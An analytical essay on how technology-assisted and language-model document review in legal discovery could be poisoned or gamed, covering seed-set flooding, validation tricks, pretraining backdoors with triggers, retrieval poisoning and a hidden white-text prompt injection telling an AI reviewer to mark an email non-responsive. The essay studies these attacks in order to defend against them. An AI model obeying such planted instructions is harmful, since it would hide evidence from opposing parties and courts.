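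In 2015, Cormack and Grossman published simulations of handling several requests together. Continuous active learning found most of the responsive documents on every part of a mixed topic. Guha and colleagues want tests on more kinds of data before accepting that the problem does not arise in legal review.

None of the court disputes they describe established that a party deliberately poisoned a TAR classifier. Qualcomm withheld its emails without using such a classifier, and the plaintiffs in *Winfield* did not persuade the court that the city had trained its classifier improperly.

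### Why validation can miss the key documents

Validation includes checking the discarded documents, which lawyers often do by reading a random sample. According to Guha and colleagues, the parties in a case against the pharmacy chain Duane Reade agreed to check these documents with 95 per cent confidence and a 2 per cent margin of error. By the standard formula, this requires a sample of 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401 documents.

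If the 21 key emails are among 1,000,000 discarded documents, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 2,401/1,000,000)²¹ ≈ 5 per cent

The lawyers would have to read about 133,000 documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the emails. Even if one turned up in a sample of 2,401 documents, it would count as a single mistake, and the result would look excellent. Someone would also have to recognise the email's importance, and the people who read the sample usually work for the producing party.

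Recall is no more sensitive. Suppose there are 100,000 other responsive documents and the review finds 80,000 of them. Recall is 80.00 per cent if the review also finds all 21 key emails, and 79.98 per cent if it misses them all. An estimate of recall based on 400 responsive documents has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, nearly 200 times that difference. Recall is an average over all responsive documents, so it is a poor guide to whether the review found a particular email, just as the 2017 bound on average loss is a poor guide to a particular prediction.

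A review can also reach an acceptable overall recall while missing most of the documents in one category. Guha and colleagues give an example with 800 responsive reports and 200 responsive emails, of which the review finds 700 reports and 50 emails. Overall recall is 75 per cent, which most parties would accept, but recall for emails is 25 per cent.

Epic made a complaint of this kind against Apple. Of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced, 2.2 million were versions of one automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that Apple could report a recall above 75 per cent while finding only 57 per cent of everything else. The arithmetic is plausible. If the other 1.6 million documents were 57 per cent of the responsive documents excluding these emails, there were about 2.8 million such documents in all. Adding the emails gives 3.8 million found out of 5.0 million, or 76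 per cent. Guha and colleagues report that the final order excluded from validation any document that made up more than 2 per cent of the collection.

A dishonest party can also distort the measurement of recall. If a sample contains 100 responsive documents and the classifier found 60, recall is 60 per cent. If the party's lawyers label 20 of the missed documents as non-responsive, measured recall rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. The party can also measure only part of the process. If a keyword search keeps 70 per cent of the responsive documents and the classifier finds 80 per cent of those, the true recall is 56 per cent, but a party that counts only the second stage can report 80 per cent. Guha and colleagues treat these as validation tricks. They could conceal the effects of poisoning, although they do not change the model.

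### Making the attack harder

Deduplication is the simplest remedy, and many protocols already require it. It would remove the 1,000 copies of each harmless email in the earlier example, but not thousands of drafts with slightly different wording.

Another approach is to group the documents by content and draw the seed set evenly from the groups. Mahoney and colleagues found that this improved performance. It also limits what an attacker gains by flooding one group. With 50 groups and 2,000 seed documents, each group supplies 40, however many copies it contains. But if the key emails are in the flooded group, the harmless documents vastly outnumber them, so the 40 drawn from it will probably all be harmless.

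Training can also give more weight to the groups on which the classifier does worst. Guha and colleagues recommend such methods but warn that a classifier built to resist strange examples may ignore unusual but genuine documents.

The same grouping makes validation more informative. If recall is 76 per cent in one group and 35 per cent in another, reviewers know where to look for missed documents, although recall can't be estimated reliably for a group with only a few responsive documents. In lawsuits over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, the protocol required a validation sample of 5,000 documents from at least six categories, some defined by search terms.

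Search terms can help a great deal when the requesting party knows what to look for. If 10,000 of the discarded documents mention the JVT, including the 21 key emails, a random sample of 1,000 of them has an 89 per cent chance of containing at least one key email. Adding 100,000 drafts that mention the JVT would reduce the chance to 17 per cent, but the reviewers would notice that most of their sample was odd, unfinished emails.

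### How much to disclose

The requesting party could check for many of these attacks if it could see the seed set. In the example with duplicates, the non-responsive half of the seed set would contain about 182 emails mentioning the JVT, many of them identical, but the requesting party would miss the attack if it saw only the responsive half.

Producing parties object to disclosing their seed documents because the selection may reveal their lawyers' strategy, which American law protects as "work product". The other side also has, by definition, no right to demand non-responsive documents, which may contain trade secrets, embarrassing messages or evidence for a different lawsuit. In 2012 a judge in New York required a party to disclose the non-responsive part of its seed set, but in 2013 a federal court in Indiana found that it had no authority to order such disclosure.

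Some lawyers also complain that requesting parties use demands for openness to raise costs, and that long negotiations may cancel out the savings from TAR. Grossman and Cormack argue that disclosing the training documents gives the requesting party "false comfort". The warning is reasonable, since a seed set can look balanced while the classifier still fails on a rare topic. It is less persuasive as an argument for disclosing nothing, because a flooded seed set would be easy to recognise.

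Sharing the classifier itself would let the other side test it on examples of their choice and discover, for instance, that it ignores the word "JVT". But a trained model may reveal private information from its training documents, and the software's maker may want to protect the design. Guha and colleagues suggest that an independent expert could examine the system under a confidentiality agreement and advise the judge. They generally prefer better measurements to wider disclosure of documents, but would still require more detail about the software, such as how it prepares the text and which words it leaves out.

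### Possible but preventable

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is possible but preventable, and that the danger is smaller than critics expect, partly because the law already punishes the most blatant methods. A party that deliberately floods its files with misleading drafts is tampering with evidence, and courts have sanctioned parties for deleting emails and altering a photograph. Lawyers who conceal documents also risk professional discipline.

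They also argue that an attack will often be incomplete. The classifier may miss some key emails but still find others, and the requesting party can still question witnesses and run keyword searches. This is how Broadcom exposed Qualcomm. Finally, a carefully negotiated protocol can block the easiest methods in advance.

The argument from punishment is weaker than the other two because punishment requires someone to detect the attack and prove intent. An engineer who limits the vocabulary, or a lawyer who trains one classifier for several requests, can give legitimate reasons for doing so. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that sanctions for withholding documents are rare, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure compliance. The Qualcomm emails were discovered only at trial, and a requesting party with less money or expertise might never have found them.

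The 2022 paper still supports TAR, since manual review and keyword searches also miss documents and often leave less evidence of how the search was done. It concludes that there was too little data to tell how often producing parties abuse TAR, so it was too early to decide whether courts needed new rules.

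## 2023 to 2026: legal review with language models

In 2023 developers of legal software began to test whether a language model could judge documents from the written instructions that lawyers already give human reviewers. This kind of review needs no seed set, so a party can't hide evidence by skewing one. But the party still writes the instructions, chooses the model and usually labels the sample used to check the results.

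### Judging one document at a time

A large review usually has a protocol, in which senior lawyers explain the case and define what makes a document responsive. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study by Omrani, Yang and colleagues at the software company Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data, turned such a protocol into a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt defined responsiveness, listed the important names and terms, and described the issues. The software sent it to the model with one document at a time. The model had to quote passages that suggested the document was responsive, give reasons for and against, and choose a score, normally from 1 (not responsive) to 4 (very responsive). A score of 2 or more counted as responsive.

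A test of GPT-4 used 133,638 documents from a live lawsuit, with senior lawyers' judgements on a sample of 547 as the reference. GPT-4 had an estimated recall of 96 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. The contract lawyers who had done the ordinary review had a recall of 55 per cent and a precision of 91 per cent. The senior lawyers could see GPT-4's output when judging the documents, which may have influenced them. Relativity was also developing a product.

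The law firm Redgrave published a newer comparison in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that one lawyer spent 18 hours on a review with aiR, Relativity's language-model tool. In the other review, 24 people spent 1,123 hours working with a classifier trained by active learning. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive ones. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

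| | aiR | Active learning with human reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents selected, of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Responsive share of the rejected documents (elusion) | 1.2% | 2.95% |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the two methods performed different tasks. A document found by active learning counted only if a human reviewer also marked it responsive, while aiR's results counted without a reviewer's agreement. When they required that agreement for both, recall was 64 per cent for active learning and 59.5 per cent for aiR. When they required it for neither, recall was 97.2 per cent for active learning and 88 per cent for aiR, but the active-learning reviewers had by then read more than three-quarters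 of the collection.

Cormack and Grossman also trained S-CAL, their own version of continuous active learning, on only 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. It roughly matched aiR, and training and running it took eight seconds once the documents had been converted to numbers. They have an interest in their own method, and by their own figures aiR's stricter setting agreed with the expert more closely than S-CAL did. Training a classifier nevertheless remains practical, so the older poisoning attacks still matter.

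The Redgrave study also exposed a weakness in validation. In its routine check, the active-learning team sampled the documents it had set aside and estimated recall at 100 per cent, but the random sample of the whole collection gave 64 per cent. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly marked a responsive document as non-responsive, the document dropped out of the production and became a training example, and the check could not detect the mistake. The reviewers apparently made these mistakes honestly, but the check would also have missed deliberately false labels.

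Checking a language model is difficult if its reasoning can sway the expert. When the researchers showed the expert aiR's reasoning on 151 documents, he changed his labels on ten to responsive and on six to borderline. Cameron notes that the reasoning may have corrected him or merely persuaded him, and that nobody tested whether it could also lead him to withdraw his responsive labels.

### Where poison could still enter

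When a model classifies each document separately without learning from it, a planted draft can't change how any other document is classified. A thousand drafts that mention the JVT mailing list would only add a thousand documents to the review. They could still do harm indirectly if lawyers adjusted the prompt to fit a sample full of them.

A simpler method for the producing party is to write a misleading prompt. An instruction to treat automated mailing-list messages as non-responsive could hide the 21 Qualcomm emails without changing the documents. This changes no training examples, so it isn't poisoning, and anyone who reads the prompt can see the instruction.

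Poisoning in the strict sense is still possible through the supplier's pretraining data. An attacker would have to publish false text before the supplier collected it, and the documents the attacker wanted to hide would have to contain the trigger. An internal project name might serve as a natural trigger, as a file path did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The backdoor in the 250-document study only made models write gibberish. A litigant would need a backdoor that made the model misjudge particular documents and that survived later training, and would have to guess years ahead which model the lawyers would use. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack on legal review.

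Public text may influence a review even without an attack. Cormack and Grossman warn that results from the opioid litigation may not apply to less famous cases, because the litigation received so much press coverage.

Fine-tuning on documents from old lawsuits is also open to poisoning, because a firm that trains a model on those documents and their labels also trains it on any planted documents and false labels among them. The attacker needs access to those cases, but fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few examples may be enough. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that, according to Relativity's documentation, neither Relativity nor Microsoft nor any third party trains models on documents submitted to aiR. The article advises customers to check this against their contracts.

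Some language-model systems search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find, so an attacker can influence the answers by planting false documents in the collection. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested this on general questions, with ten false documents for each of 100 questions in a collection of 5.2 million, or about 0.019 per cent. Before any filtering, the proportion of false documents retrieved was above 92 per cent. Planting more could weaken the attack. With 25 per question, the false documents formed a tighter cluster, a filter removed many of them, and the attack's success rate fell to 19 per cent.

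Omrani and colleagues built a prototype that did not search a collection, but they suggested connecting it to a knowledge base made from the documents under review. Planted drafts could then affect the judgement on other documents. This would be knowledge-base poisoning, not data poisoning in the strict sense.

Indirect prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a document. An employee could use a line of white text in an email to tell any AI reviewer to score the email as non-responsive. aiR reads the text extracted from a document, so it might receive words that a person looking at the page would not notice. The instructions affect only the document that contains them if the review handles documents separately.

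The legal trade press uses looser terms. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* describes crafted inputs to a finished model as "inference-time poisoning" and warns that corrupted data could make AI-assisted review harder to defend in court. It reports no tests, and nobody appears to have published a test of legal review software against planted documents or hidden instructions. The high recall figures above are therefore weak evidence of how well AI-assisted review would withstand an attack.

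### What courts have required

Courts have treated language-model review mainly as a question of validation and disclosure. In March 2025 a federal court in California wrote in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that a discovery protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that later that year the parties in a discrimination case proposed a protocol that named generative AI as an agreed method for responsiveness review.

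In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn disclosed that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness for 204,444 documents. LinkedIn had used no seed or training set, and people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimate, the error rates and the number of human reviewers. In June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request. The parties' existing protocol required them to disclose only that they were using TAR, and she wanted evidence of a specific deficiency before allowing an inquiry into the review.

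Andrew Peck, who approved TAR in 2012 and now works at a law firm, and his colleague Reema Holz call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the plaintiffs did not challenge the use of aiR itself, so the acceptance was partly by default. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. A requesting party must therefore find a gap in the documents it received before it can see the figures that might show documents are missing.

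Two days after the *Schulte* order, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) contrast the two rulings in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* and suggest that courts may differ when the parties have no agreed protocol. A sample like Uber's could reveal a seed set flooded with harmless documents. A review without training documents has no such sample, so the prompt becomes the most useful thing to inspect.

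The parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to a protocol, adopted by the court in July 2026, that requires each side to identify the model, its version and where it runs, and to provide all prompts. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) adds that a party must disclose any later change to a prompt within three business days. The article expresses surprise that the parties had not claimed the prompts as attorney work product, as Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to do.

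The *Cerebras* protocol also requires a sample of the documents that the AI rejects, with 95 per cent confidence and a 2-point margin of error. Under the order, as quoted in Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*, elusion "shall not exceed 3%". A review can meet this limit and still miss many responsive documents. The human review in the Redgrave study missed more than a third of them, but its elusion rate on the expert's sample was 2.95 per cent, so it would have passed. If only 2 per cent of a collection is responsive, a review that finds nothing would also pass.

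Other decisions and guidance do not settle how much lawyers must reveal about their tools and prompts. A federal judge in Connecticut rejected an attempt to withhold the prompts an expert witness used to sift Shell's documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). That ruling concerned an expert's method, not a party's own production. Judges quoted in JD Supra's *Hear from the Judges* regard statistical sampling as essential.

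In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It found the technology acceptable in principle as a supplement to human review, under rigorous checks. Vandercruyssen, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes an existing court form for business cases in England and Wales. The parties record on it how they will carry out disclosure, which makes them accountable if they later disagree.

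None of these rulings deals with poisoning. Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to certify that a discovery response rests on a reasonable inquiry, and leaves the choice of safeguards to the lawyer.

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A company's lawyers who sort its documents to hand over to the other side aren't acting for a judicial authority, so their software appears to fall outside this category. The same software could fall within it if a judge or arbitrator used it to examine the evidence.

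Even for systems on that list, the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it applies from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments setting these dates had come into force.

### Certificates for a trained classifier

A legal review that still trains a classifier could in principle use Levine and Feizi's partition certificates. Nobody appears to have applied them to legal documents, so the argument below is an inference from their proof.

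In the earlier example of 100 models that vote 73 to 27, the certificate covers at most 23 added or deleted training documents, which is far too few if an employee has planted 1,000 drafts in the training set. If the lawyers drew 2,000 training documents at random from a collection of a million, they would pick up only about two of the drafts. But active learning chooses each new document according to what the classifier has already learned, so one planted draft can change which other documents enter the training set, and the proof no longer holds.

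With a fixed training set, the party could assign documents to parts by author. The software would hash the author's name instead of the text, so everything one person wrote would go to the same part and could change only one model's vote. A 73–27 vote would then be safe from up to 23 dishonest authors, however many drafts each planted. The rules for turning text into features would also have to be fixed in advance, since a vocabulary built from the whole collection would let one author influence every model.

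One drawback is that the parts become uneven. In the LinkedIn case, the files of two of the 19 employees came to about 800 gigabytes. If one author wrote 600 of 2,000 training documents, all 600 would go into one part, and the other 99 parts would have about 14 each. At the Redgrave collection's rate of 7.3 per cent, 14 random documents include one responsive document on average, and about a third of those parts would have none. A model can't learn to recognise responsive documents from a part that has none. Using 20 larger parts would help, but no certificate could then cover more than ten authors.

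Grouping by author can also concentrate a rare topic in one part. If the software treats the JVT mailing list as an author, all its messages go to the same part, and 99 of the 100 models are trained without them. Those models might vote overwhelmingly that the 21 key emails are not responsive, and the certificate would then guarantee that no attack could change this wrong answer.

The name on a document may also be false. Login records are more reliable, but one person may control several accounts. Colleagues may also quote a planted email in their replies, which puts the same text under their names. If 50 colleagues do so, the text can reach up to 50 models, more than the certificate covers.

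The certificate also gives no protection against the party that assigns the labels. The same legal team labels the documents in every part, so one misleading instruction to its reviewers can corrupt all 100 models. The party could group documents by reviewer to limit each dishonest reviewer to one vote, but the reviewers would still follow the same instructions. Such a certificate could help honest lawyers who worry about a dishonest employee, but it would do little for an opponent who distrusts the lawyers.

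### Testing review software in advance

The 2017 loss bound is poorly suited to a live case because calculating it requires clean data. The producing party may not know whether its files are clean, and the requesting party has no reason to trust an assurance that they are.

A certified bound is better suited to testing review software before a case. A tester could compute the bound on a public collection with trusted labels, much as Steinhardt and colleagues proposed for the design stage. Guha and colleagues propose that a working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, develop benchmark methods for technology-assisted review (TAR). They warn that private benchmarks favour parties with documents from many earlier cases, which is a reason to use a public collection.

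The tester would have to adapt the loss, because responsive documents are rare. In the Redgrave collection, a classifier that rejected every document would have an error rate of only 7.3 per cent. A certificate of at most 10 per cent error, like the one for the dog and fish photographs, would allow such a classifier. In a 2009 benchmark of legal searches that Cormack and Grossman cite, only 0.6 per cent of documents were responsive for the median topic, so the error limit would have to be far lower still.

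Giving more weight to the loss on responsive documents would make these misses count, and the bound would still hold because the weighted loss remains convex. To give both classes equal influence in the Redgrave collection, the tester would have to weight each responsive document about 13 times as heavily as a non-responsive one. An attacker's false examples labelled responsive would get the same extra weight, so their contribution to the bound could be up to 13 times as large. The bound was already loose for text in 2017.
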